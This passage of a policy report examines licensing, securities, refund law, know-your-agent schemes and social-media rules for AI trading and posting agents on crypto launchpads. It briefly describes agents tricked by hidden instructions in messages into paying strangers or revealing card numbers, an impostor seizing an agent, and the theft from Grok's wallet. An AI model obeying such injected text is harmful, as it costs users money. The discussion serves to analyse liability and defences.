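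However, defining control too broadly is risky. Klungness and colleagues point out that a platform might need a licence because of powers it built to prevent fraud. A launchpad that adds a pause button after a theft could then take on more legal duties than a competitor that never adds one. It would be better to treat the power to send a customer's money somewhere new as control, and to exclude a power that can only refuse a payment or delay it briefly. FinCEN already takes a similar approach to second signatures. California's definition mostly conflicts with this approach, although the word "indefinitely" might exempt a short pause.

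### The Tornado Cash prosecution

Tornado Cash is the best-known test of whether someone can run a money-transmitting business without controlling the money. It is a mixer, a service that pools deposits from many people and lets them withdraw to new addresses, so outsiders can't easily link withdrawals to deposits. The pools are smart contracts that nobody can alter, and the developers had no keys to users' deposits. Prosecutors say criminals, including North Korean hackers, laundered more than $1 billion through it.

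Roman Storm, one of the founders of Tornado Cash, argued before trial that a business without control over funds can't transmit them. In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla disagreed, because the criminal statute covers transferring funds for the public "by any and all means" and, in her view, doesn't require control. She treated FinCEN's question about whether a business has total control over funds as guidance for wallet companies, not as a general limit on the crime.

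Prosecutors then narrowed the charge in 2025, dropping the claim that Storm had failed to register but keeping the claim that he had helped transmit money he knew to be criminal. On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on conspiracy to launder money or to violate sanctions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. Prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges. Failla has moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, and Storm's request for an acquittal was still undecided at the time, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

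The conviction is a limited warning to launchpads. It depended on what Storm knew about criminal money, so it has little bearing on an honest company that gives beginners a trading agent. A launchpad would be closer to Storm's position if it learned that one of its agents was laundering stolen tokens and kept collecting fees from it, whether or not the launchpad held a key. No appeals court has reviewed the ruling on control. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not approve new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose makers lack custody and control, but a later administration could reverse that policy.

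### Advice and trading for others

A launchpad that never takes custody of users' assets can still need a licence because its agents recommend or choose investments. In the United States, whether it needs one depends mainly on whether those investments are securities, such as shares or tokens that represent shares.

On 13 April 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a statement on when a wallet interface can help people trade crypto securities without registering as a broker. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) summarizes the conditions. The user must initiate the transaction from a wallet they control. The interface may charge the user a fixed fee or percentage, but may not recommend a trade, use its own discretion, handle the user's money or take payment from a trading venue. The statement doesn't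 cover wallets whose provider controls the keys, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026).

A chat service that turns "buy $50 of this tokenised share" into a transaction for the user to sign might qualify. An agent told to "grow my savings" almost certainly would not, because the agent picks the share, the amount and the timing. It would also struggle to meet the condition that the software prepare trades using objective rules that are disclosed in advance and that outsiders can verify. An agent can respond differently to the same prompt, as an International Monetary Fund note quoted in *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) points out, so a launchpad could hardly publish the rule by which its model chooses.

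A launchpad that fails these conditions loses the staff's assurance, which isn't binding and lapses after five years, but it doesn't automatically become a broker. In 2024 Judge Failla dismissed the SEC's claim that Coinbase had acted as a broker through its self-custody wallet, partly because users kept control of their assets and decisions. That reasoning would help a launchpad much less if its agent makes the decisions. Two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC in June how the rules on brokerage and advice apply to trading agents. The securities industry's trade association, SIFMA (2026), wants a formal rule to replace the staff statement.

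A person who gives advice about securities for pay is generally an investment adviser, but the Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal commentary are not. An agent like AIXBT, which posts the same market commentary to everyone on X, has a decent claim to be a publisher, but an agent that gives Dana buying advice based on Dana's balance does not. Registering as an adviser wouldn't yet bring the full anti-money-laundering duties, because the US has postponed the rule imposing them to 1 January 2028, according to the accounting firm BDO.

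Agents that trade only bitcoin or ether mostly fall outside these federal rules, because US regulators don't treat either as a security. Federal derivatives law covers advice on crypto futures, but not on ordinary purchases. The Clarity Act would have filled part of this gap.

MiCA covers personal advice and discretionary management for any crypto-asset within its scope. A firm that offers either must ask about the client's experience, goals and ability to bear losses, and must not invest for a client if it finds the service unsuitable for them. Portfolio managers also can't keep commissions from third parties. If a launchpad's agents manage customers' crypto and the launchpad earns fees from the tokens they buy, it would have to change its business as well as apply for a licence.

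Regulators have been clearer about who is responsible for an agent inside a licensed firm. Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA), which regulates crypto in the emirate outside its international financial centre, requires each licensed company to name two senior "Responsible Individuals" who answer for its compliance. They have to be people, so a company couldn't appoint its agent or blame the agent for a breach. The EU's securities regulator said in 2024 that the management of an investment services firm remains responsible whether people or AI tools make the decisions. Both positions depend on there being a firm with managers. On a launchpad, the person with the most say over the agent may be Dana, who needs no licence to run an agent with Dana's own money and so doesn't have to name a responsible person.

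### Agent tokens as securities

Securities law can apply to the sale of a token even if the agent never trades. Under the test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a security includes any arrangement in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Ben and Chloe certainly put in money and probably hoped for profits, but it is harder to determine whose efforts they were relying on.

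In February 2025 SEC staff said that typical meme coins aren't securities, because buyers rely on market sentiment rather than on anyone's work. That view would probably cover a token that Dana sold purely as a joke. If Dana promised to improve the agent and use its logo income to buy back tokens, buyers would be relying on Dana's work, and the token would look much more like a share. The Commission issued broader guidance on crypto and securities law in March 2026, as WilmerHale notes, but whether a token is a security still depends heavily on what the seller promises.

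Agents make those promises harder to control. Dana could launch a harmless joke, and overnight the agent could tell its followers on X that its trading skill will make them rich. Dana would have trouble arguing that this was someone else's sales pitch. A launchpad might also face questions about whether it is running an unregistered exchange if many of the tokens on its bonding curves turned out to be securities.

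EU law depends less on what the seller promises. If a token is a financial instrument, ordinary securities law applies. Otherwise, MiCA generally requires anyone offering it to the public to publish a white paper describing the project and its risks. Offers that raise no more than €1 million in a year, or that go to fewer than 150 people in each member state, don't need a white paper. But whoever makes the offer must still be a company or other legal entity. Dana, acting alone, apparently couldn't offer the agent's token to the European public at all, and a beginner could easily break this rule by clicking "launch".

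### Payments the user authorised but did not intend

A licence doesn't guarantee that a user gets their money back after an agent makes a bad payment. Refunds depend on payment law, which mostly distinguishes between authorised and unauthorised payments. It offers little help when the user gave the agent general permission to spend but would have refused the specific payment if asked.

Regulation E, the main rule for US bank transfers and debit cards, treats a payment as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority. Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account counts as authorisation, and what happens if the agent then breaks the consumer's instructions. The regulation's official commentary answers the second question for humans. If a consumer lends a card to a relative who spends more than agreed, the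 consumer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission. A court seems likely to treat an agent the same way, or as the consumer's own tool, and the consumer would bear the loss in either case.

Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. A purchase by someone with the cardholder's apparent authority is authorised, but the cardholder can dispute goods that never arrive or that differ from what the merchant agreed to supply. The cardholder could therefore dispute an empty box, but not flights that the agent booked for the wrong weekend.

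Stablecoin users have much weaker protection. Klungness and colleagues note that Regulation E doesn't cover crypto-native payments. In January 2025 the US consumer finance regulator proposed applying the law behind Regulation E to stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal that May. One federal judge in New York accepted that crypto can count as "funds" under that law, but another rejected a customer's claim because the account was for investment.

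| What went wrong | US debit or credit card | Stablecoins in a wallet the user holds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong thing within its budget | Authorised, so the user depends on the merchant's returns policy | No refund right under payment law |
| The agent ignored the user's instructions | Probably authorised until the user withdraws permission | No refund right under payment law |
| A stranger's message tricked the agent into paying | Unsettled, but close to a person tricked into paying, which usually counts as authorised | A claim against the thief, if anyone can find them |
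| A stranger stole the card number or key and paid | Unauthorised, with a limit on the user's loss if they report it promptly | A claim against the thief, or a freeze if the issuer acts in time |

The cases in the last two rows can begin with the same prompt injection, and an operator would see little difference between them. If the hidden text gets the agent to reveal a card number, the thief makes the payment and the user is probably protected. The user may not be protected if the text gets the agent to make the payment itself.

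European law comes closer to recognising unintended payments. For most online payments, the customer's authentication must be tied to a specific amount and recipient. This works for a purchase approved on screen, but not for an agent that will choose the shop next week. Payers also have eight weeks to reclaim a card payment or direct debit if they approved it without an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who told an agent to book a cheap hotel and found a charge of €900 might use this right. It covers only unexpected amounts, so it would not help a user whose agent booked a €90 room in the wrong town. For stablecoins, these protections can apply only where a payment firm handles the transfer, since a user who alone holds the keys has no provider to ask for a refund.

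Klungness and colleagues caution that no court or regulator has yet tested signed mandates as evidence. A good record can also count against the user. In Wagman's holiday example, a perfect mandate would prove that the family had authorised up to $5,000 for travel, and the bank could cite it to refuse a refund.

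## Know-your-agent checks

A signed mandate can show what a family allowed an agent to spend, but a shop that gets an order from the agent also wants to know whose agent it is. Card networks, crypto developers and standards bodies are building know-your-agent (KYA) checks to find out. The name comes from banks' know-your-customer duties, but KYA is still mostly voluntary, and different schemes use the name for quite different checks.

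### Four questions under one name

In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026), the digital identity consultant David Birch says a merchant has to establish which agent placed an order, whom the agent acts for, and whether that person told it to place the order. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent's reliability as a separate matter that an identity credential does not cover.

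| Question | The answer for Dana's agent | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is acting? | The agent Dana created, not an impostor using its name | A signature from a key registered to that agent |
| Who is behind it? | Dana | An identity document, or a bank that already knows Dana |
| What may it do? | Spend up to $100 on artwork | A signed mandate, or limits in the wallet |
| Does it behave as authorised? | It buys the illustration and ignores orders hidden in the seller's messages | Tests before release and monitoring afterwards |

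When a company wants to borrow, the bank looks it up in a state registry, finds out who manages it and contacts those people to confirm that the person asking has authority (*How to Count AIs*, 2026). Agents have no comparable official register. Their behaviour doesn't identify them either, because the same prompt can lead to different actions (*AI Identity*, 2026).

An agent can also change while its name stays the same. Dana's agent might run on a new model next month and still sign with the old key. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that model developers signal major changes, so that someone checks the agent again. It also recommends credentials that cover only listed powers, expire, and can't be passed on by the agent.

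### From registration to revocation

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, with help from Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for websites. Shops have long blocked bots, and Visa (2025) warned that their filters could now turn away paying customers' agents. Under the protocol, a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The developer of a shopping agent applies to Visa, which vets the agent and issues it a signing key, according to VentureBeat. Visa publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the agent's signatures but not to forge them.
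2. When the agent visits a shop's website, it attaches a signature, a time window, a number that works only once, and a tag for either browsing or paying.
3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, finds the public key, checks the time, the number and the tag, and verifies the signature.
4. The shop decides whether to deal with the agent.

*Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains the system with a sample request whose signature is valid for an hour and covers the website's address and the path of the page, but not the contents of a basket. Separately signed records carry information about the customer and the payment. Mastercard's developer guide, *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, lists a Visa-issued token that identifies the consumer. The token includes the same one-use number as the request, which makes it hard for a thief to attach the token to another request.

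Cloudflare also plans a setting that admits every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard. Many shops will probably use it, since few have staff who could judge agents individually. In practice, the card networks' vetting would then determine which agents those shops admit.

If the agent's key leaks, Visa has to remove the matching public key from its directory. Cloudflare keeps copies of keys it has already fetched, so it would also have to discard its copy. Otherwise, it could keep accepting the thief's signatures. Withdrawing the key doesn't reverse purchases the thief has already made.

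Revoking one agent's credential may also block other customers' agents. Lohe and Allen describe the protocol as authenticating "each agent developer", which suggests that Visa registers a product rather than each customer's copy of it. If Virtuals registered this way, Dana's agent would share its credential with thousands of others. Visa could identify Virtuals but would need Virtuals to identify Dana, and revoking the credential would stop purchases by all of those agents.

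### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A valid signature shows that the signer controls the private key tied to an identifier, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains. A thief with a copy of the key can also produce a valid signature. The signature doesn't show which model wrote the request, whether a hidden instruction misled that model, or whether the operator is honest.

*How to Count AIs* proposes the certificates behind secure websites as a model for agents because browsers already check them on a global scale. It estimates that a similar check on an agent would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. A certificate shows that the browser has reached the site named in the address bar, but fraudulent shops have certificates too, so a similar check would not show that an agent is honest.

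Signatures would have helped in only some of the known incidents. In *Agents of Chaos*, a stranger took control of the agent Ash by copying its owner's display name, and checking for a signature from the owner's key would have exposed the impostor. A signature would not have prevented the theft from Grok's wallet, because Grok's reply came from its real account and its signature would have been valid. Bankr identified the agent correctly but wrongly treated its reply as a sign that the wallet's owner wanted the transfer.

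Birch makes a related criticism of the card networks' schemes, which is that registration shows a shop that a network knows the agent but doesn't by itself give legally recognised proof of whom the agent represents or what that person has authorised. The problem is worse when the customer is a company, because the credential is, in Birch's words, "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the chain of authority starts with a shell company.

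### The framework from Ant, Mastercard and Visa

On 10 September 2026 Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, began working with Mastercard and Visa on a shared know-your-agent (KYA) framework. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) lists three parts: linking each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business; certifying it against common security and behaviour requirements; and monitoring its transactions continuously. Monitoring is the most promising part because it could catch an agent that has a valid credential but starts to misbehave.

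The word "or" in the first part allows different kinds of links. Investigators can learn whom to ask from a link to the company that runs a shopping assistant, and whose money the agent spends from a link to a cardholder. For a launchpad, they would usually need both.

Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, said that an agent registered with Ant wouldn't have to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Yet each network will still do its own verification and make its own decisions. The networks may share evidence and still reach separate verdicts, but they haven't published enough to tell. Vaughn, writing for the crypto news site Forkast, complains that the framework has no specifications, governance or timeline.

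The networks can enforce whatever they agree on. Birch reports that Mastercard lets only registered agents transact through its agent payment system and has enabled all its European card issuers to take part. No crypto registry can exclude agents from payments in this way.

### Moltbook's registry of owners

When Meta bought the social network Moltbook in March 2026, Meta vice-president Vishal Shah praised it for creating "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The only link to an owner was a sign-in through X, which showed that someone controlled an X account. That is useful for tracing a prankster but is much weaker than checking someone's legal identity.

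The registry had already had a serious security failure. Within days of Moltbook's launch in January, journalists reported that its database was open to the public, including 1.5 million agents' API keys. Anyone could have taken a key and posted as that agent, and the agent's "verified" status would have made the impersonation more convincing. Moltbook closed the hole and reset all the keys. The leak included only about 35,000 email addresses, so many of the agents may not have had an owner of their own on record.

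Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by the time of the sale. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that counted more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,704, or roughly 12%, were active over three weeks.

### ERC-8004 on public blockchains

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains without anyone's permission. Registration creates an NFT that serves as the agent's identity and can link to a file describing what the agent does. A second registry collects ratings from other users. The design also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had launched one on the main networks by May 2026.

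*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. ERC-8004 guarantees only a link to a wallet, while the owner writes the rest and nobody has to check it. The owner can also sell the NFT, so a buyer could use the agent's good reputation to cheat people. The Singapore recommendation that agents not pass on credentials wouldn't prevent this, because a person makes the transfer.

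The registry has grown quickly, reaching 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, according to *Web3 x AI Agents*. Some of the registration pattern is consistent with people using many wallets in the hope of getting the free tokens that crypto projects often give to early users.

### What the ERC-8004 study found

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study from June 2026, examined all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch to 13 May. They collected the blockchain records, downloaded the files that the registrations linked to, and sorted the agents into four groups:

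| Group | Share of registrations | What the registration looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 49.5% | Little or no usable information, and no later activity by the owner |
| Inert template | 47.0% | A fairly complete file, often mass-produced, that the owner then left alone |
| Active but thin | About 2.6% | Later activity by the owner, but a poor file |
| Genuine | 0.9% | A fairly complete file and later activity by the owner |

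Xiong and colleagues scored the files by combining seven yes-or-no tests, such as whether the file had a valid format, a description and a declared service. They measured activity by whether the owner later updated the registration or answered reviews.

The researchers drew the line between poor and complete files at the median score, so roughly half the registrations would be rated poor however good the registry was. "Genuine" also doesn't mean that anyone tested the agent. An agent that worked from the first day and never needed an update would count as inert, while an owner who kept editing a broken agent's file could make the agent look genuine.

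The same study also reports simpler measures that avoid the median problem. About a quarter of all registrations had no link to a file. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared a service, or about 7% overall. The share of agents that could do something useful was therefore probably higher than 0.9%, but still small.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) documents mass registration. The first 10,000 agents appeared within eight hours and belonged to just 394 wallets. Only 72 of these agents had a description that Liu's software could retrieve and read.

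The ratings are less reliable than the identities. The standard accepts almost any number as a rating and takes a plain average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, for a total of about 155,000, so one new rating of −155,000 would bring its average down to about zero. Submitting a rating on Base typically costs $0.0027.

The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still rate them from another wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. These were 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, since one exchange can fund many strangers' wallets. But at least 98.7% of ratings on each network had no evidence of a payment or a task, so there is little reason to trust the ratings from unflagged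 reviewers.

Xiong and colleagues recommend hiding inactive agents from searches, requiring proof of a transaction with each rating, and capping the influence of each person instead of each address. The cap is the hardest to reconcile with open registration, because it requires knowing which addresses belong to the same person.

| Scheme | Which software? | Who is behind it? | What may it do? | Does it behave? |
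|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's protocol | A signature from a registered key | A vetted developer, sometimes with a link to a cardholder | A tag for browsing or paying, plus optional payment data | Vetting before approval |
| Ant, Mastercard and Visa | Shared recognition planned | A link to an operator, cardholder or business planned | Each network decides | Certification and monitoring planned |
| Moltbook | An API key | The holder of an X account | Post and comment on Moltbook | The owner has to watch it |
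| ERC-8004 | An NFT number | A wallet address | Whatever the owner writes in the file | Public ratings that are cheap to fake |

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might eventually bring some order to this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments on a wider range of questions than most KYA schemes cover: how to identify and authorise agents, how to audit them, how to stop people from later denying what an agent did, and how to limit prompt injection.

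More than 600 responses came in, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session on the results. NIST was last known to be planning the demonstration project. In June, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting views on the project's scope and promised a draft description later, according to the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The final product would be a practice guide with worked examples, Biometric Update reports. Companies wouldn't have to follow it, although courts and regulators often treat NIST guides as evidence of good practice.

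### What earlier identity duties achieved

Online marketplaces offer the closest precedent. Since June 2023, the US INFORM Consumers Act has required them to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of sellers who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 in a year. Marketplaces must suspend sellers who don't cooperate. Sellers with more than $20,000 in annual sales on a site generally must also give shoppers their name and contact details.

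The law made seller checks routine and gave regulators specific requirements to enforce. In September 2025 the marketplace Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle the first federal case under it. There is much less evidence on whether the law achieved its main purpose of reducing sales of stolen and counterfeit goods.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring marketplaces, except small ones, to identify business sellers before they start selling. This has made sellers easier to trace, but it hasn't stopped the sale of bad products. In July 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that shoppers on Temu were very likely to come across illegal products. Identity checks on agents have the same limit, because an agent with a valid credential can still send a scam.

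In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies be required to identify their foreign customers and report those training certain large AI models. Hackers had been renting American servers to hide where their attacks came from. No final rule is known to have followed, so the proposal has not helped trace any hackers. It would also have required foreign resellers to check their own customers, whom the cloud company can't see. Model developers have the same problem with launchpads, whose users they can't see.

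### Checks that grow with money and reach

A KYA scheme could be lenient towards someone trying out a small agent, as the American seller law is towards someone who sells a few old coats. FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol* describes a rating Ant already has that adjusts an agent's autonomy according to how trustworthy it seems. Three tiers might be enough for launchpads, and the thresholds here are only starting points.

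| What the agent can do | Check on the operator | Check on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Move up to $200 a month and reach up to 10,000 people | A working email address or phone number, and a payment method or small deposit | A registered key and an enforced spending cap |
| Move up to $5,000 a month or reach up to a million people | Confirmation from a bank, card issuer or digital identity service that a real adult is responsible | A list of permitted recipients and a way to pause the agent |
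| Move or reach more than that, or sell a token to the public | Government identification, or company records that show who controls the company, renewed yearly | Independent tests, continuous monitoring, and a new check when its model or powers change |

The limits should apply to all of an operator's agents combined, or people will split a large agent into fifty small ones. A launchpad can't enforce this perfectly in the lowest tier, where it has little information about its users. A refundable $20 deposit per agent would still help, because running a thousand agents would tie up $20,000, while an ERC-8004 rating costs a fraction of a cent.

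Checks triggered by money and by reach also need different timing. A launchpad can block a transfer that would take an agent over its limit until the operator completes the next check. It can't predict which posts will go viral, so an operator whose agent's post suddenly reaches two million people should get a few days to provide identification. The launchpad would also need audience figures from the social platform, which it may not have. Labelling an account as automated doesn't replace these checks, because the label doesn't reveal who runs the account.

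Under this scheme, nobody could have moved Grok's tokens through Bankr. The wallet held well over $5,000, and nobody had accepted responsibility for it, so Bankr would have had to block large transfers. Identity checks would have made little difference in the Lobstar Wilde case, because the operator was already publicly known.

### Privacy, exclusion, stolen identities and cost

Any company that collects identity documents becomes a target for data theft. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside contractor. Launchpads are often young companies, and Moltbook failed to protect its agents' keys, so it would be unwise to have such companies store large numbers of identity documents.

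Birch suggests that a merchant needs to know a few facts, such as that the customer is real, is over 18 and agreed to the purchase. A shop rarely needs the passport itself. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, which should let people prove such facts without showing a whole document. A launchpad could likewise store a bank's confirmation instead of Dana's papers.

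*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stronger separation for China. The government's identity system would verify the owner, the platform running the agent would never learn the owner's name, and investigators could obtain it only through a formal legal process. This design protects users well from companies, but how well it protects them from the state depends on how fair that legal process is. This matters a great deal to someone whose agent publicly criticizes officials. A private identity provider and an independent court would be safer in some countries, though not in all.

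Checks can also exclude honest people. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many others have documents that foreign software can't read. The lowest tier would let them run small agents, and a launchpad could accept a local bank's confirmation of identity for larger ones. Hobbyists could also be excluded if shops admit only agents registered with card networks. A careful programmer running an agent on a laptop may have no affordable way to register, while a large company could register a careless agent and be admitted.

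Criminals will get around some of the checks. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a service called OnlyFake sold convincing images of fake IDs for $15, and a reporter used one to pass an identity check at the crypto exchange OKX. Other criminals buy accounts from people who passed the check honestly. The innocent person whose name is on the account may then be the first suspect, so investigators should treat a verified name as a lead, not as proof of guilt. Platforms may catch more of this fraud by looking for many agents that share a device, a source of funds or a payout address than by asking for another document.

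The direct cost of identity checks is easier to bear. Stripe has charged about $1.50 to verify an identity document. At that price, checking one operator for each of the 44,000 projects reported on Virtuals would cost $66,000, less than half of what Virtuals keeps from its product fees in a typical month. Staff to handle appeals and suspicious cases would add to this. Launchpads probably worry more about losing beginners who give up when a service that promised an agent in two minutes asks for a passport. That is a good reason to check only operators whose agents handle large sums or reach a large audience.

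## Rules for agents that post on social media

A launchpad can learn who Dana is through an identity check, but people who come across Dana's agent on X see only a profile and some posts. X's rules and a few disclosure laws determine whether those people find out that software writes the posts and who runs it. X's ability to enforce its rules depends on how the agent accesses the account.

### Ways into an account

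The official way for an agent to post is through the platform's API, an interface that lets programs send it requests. A developer registers an app with X and receives keys. X can then tell which app made a request, and can limit or block that app. X also runs a server that lets AI agents use the API as a tool.

Beginners are more likely to use the API through a delegated login. A launchpad sends Dana to a page on X that lists the permissions it wants, such as reading and posting. If Dana approves, the launchpad gets an access token that lets it use the account without Dana's password. Under X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, this approval isn't enough for automated posting. The launchpad must also describe the automated actions, get express consent to them and stop as soon as the user asks. If it substantially changes what its software does, it must ask for consent again.

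With browser automation, the agent signs in to the website using Dana's password or a saved cookie that keeps a browser logged in, then clicks buttons as a person would. X bans this method, which can lead to permanent suspension under X's *Developer Guidelines*.

| Access | What X can see | What X can revoke | What the operator can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| API with the operator's own keys | The app, its registered developer and its requests | The keys or the account | The keys |
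| Delegated login | The service, the account it acts for and its requests | The service's access or the account | The service's pass |
| Browser automation | A browser session, plus clues such as timing and internet address | The account | Only the password and open sessions |

Outsiders have less data about posts than X does. X's API used to include a "source" field naming the app that sent each post, which gave researchers a simple way to spot automated posts. X's *Changelog* records the field's removal from the API in December 2022.

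### What X and Meta allow

X permits a good deal of automated posting but is much stricter about agents that contact people.

| What Dana's agent might do | X's rule |
|---|---|
| Post a new design every morning | Allowed if the posts aren't repetitive |
| Write its own replies to people who mention it | Needs X's written approval in advance, with one reply per interaction and a way to opt out |
| Reply to anyone who posts "I need a logo" | Banned as unsolicited |
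| Send a welcome message to each new follower | Banned, because following an account isn't a request for contact |
| Like posts about design | Banned unless a person initiates each like |
| Post automatically about trending topics | Banned |
| Send a crypto tip when a user asks for one | Allowed, subject to financial regulation |

On X, an automated account must carry an "Automated" label, link to an account that a human manages, and disclose in its bio that it is a bot and who operates it. The human-managed account can be pseudonymous, because X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy doesn't require people to display their real identity.

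The same policy bans impersonation and invented personas that deceive people. It allows a parody account if the account has a parody label, uses a different picture from its target's, and includes a word such as "parody" in its bio and at the start of its name. One person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes. Dana could therefore run separate agents for logos and weather reports, but not ten agents that all praise Dana's token.

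X also bans the sale of accounts. The owner of an agent registered under ERC-8004 can sell its blockchain identity, but X's rules don't allow the sale to include the agent's X account and followers.

Meta's best-known rules address deception more than automation. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as sophisticated deception by hostile groups using false identities, whatever they post about. Meta removes the fake accounts, pages and groups directly involved in such a network, but may leave a genuine group in place after removing the people who infiltrated it.

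Facebook expects personal profiles to use people's everyday names, so an agent would normally need a page instead. On Messenger, Meta requires a notice that a chat is automated wherever the law requires one. The notice must appear at the start of a chat, after a long gap and when a bot takes over from a person.

### How X enforces its rules

On 23 February 2026, X began blocking replies sent through its API unless the original author had mentioned or quoted the replying account. The block was part of a campaign that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called "Operation Kill the bots" (PiunikaWeb, 2026). According to OpenTweet's *Fix* (2026), a help page from a company that sells posting software, the block doesn't apply to customers on X's Enterprise plan.

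A technical block works immediately and doesn't require X to judge each reply. But it works best against people who use the official interface. A spammer can switch to browser automation, where X has to guess which sessions are run by software.

In July X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes Bier as saying using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop" goes against X's mission. The marketing agency Relevant Audience reports that some spammers had used X's Grok, and that one operator changed methods 40 times in six months. That is a new method every four or five days, so X can't rely on occasional sweeps.

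In September, X also sued two users in London, alleging that they ran a cluster of Bitcoin accounts as one operation to fake engagement and collect payments from X. Torpey (2026), in *Elon Musk's X Sues Bitcoin Account Network It Says Farmed £207,000*, reports that X wants back at least £207,384 and puts its investigation and clean-up costs at £75,000 or more. Even if X wins, spending that much on one network makes sense only when a lot of money is at stake and X can find someone to repay it.

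### The dispute with Eliza Labs

In June 2025 X suspended dozens of accounts tied to meme tokens, crypto trading tools and agents, including those of Pump.fun, a token launchpad, and ElizaOS, an agent framework. X gave no public explanation at the time, and some people in the industry suspected the accounts had broken its API rules, according to The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s*.

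Eliza Labs, the company behind ElizaOS, had launched a no-code agent launchpad that April. On 27 August, the company and its founder, Shaw Walters, sued X in a federal court in California. They alleged that X had extracted technical information from them, launched copycat products and suspended their accounts to keep a competitor out. They also said X had pressed them to buy a licence for $50,000 a month, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025). No court has tested these allegations.

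In October the California judge moved the case to Texas because X's terms of service specify where users must sue, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). That December, the court dismissed the claims at Eliza Labs' own request (MLex, *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court*, 2025). The dismissal was "with prejudice", so Eliza Labs can't bring the same claims again. MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* describes an agreement to drop all claims.

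X restored both accounts at about the same time, after roughly six months. The timing suggests a settlement, but neither side had announced one by 31 December, according to MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025). As a result, nobody knows whether a US court would let X exclude an agent company that competes with Grok.

The suspension still hurt Eliza Labs. Walters wrote that "We almost died" without X, and the token's price rose by more than 150% within a day of the accounts' return, but the recovery was brief. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Walters declared the token "dead" in August 2026, after a settlement with token holders who had sued Eliza Labs in a separate case.

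### Laws that require a bot to identify itself

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

The law is narrower than its name suggests. It covers only accounts where a person is responsible for almost none of the activity, so Dana's account might fall outside it if Dana wrote a third of the posts. It applies to sales of "goods or services". A bot that only tells jokes sells neither, and it is debatable whether a meme token is a good or a service. The law has no enforcement provisions, so the state would have to rely on other laws, such as its unfair competition law.

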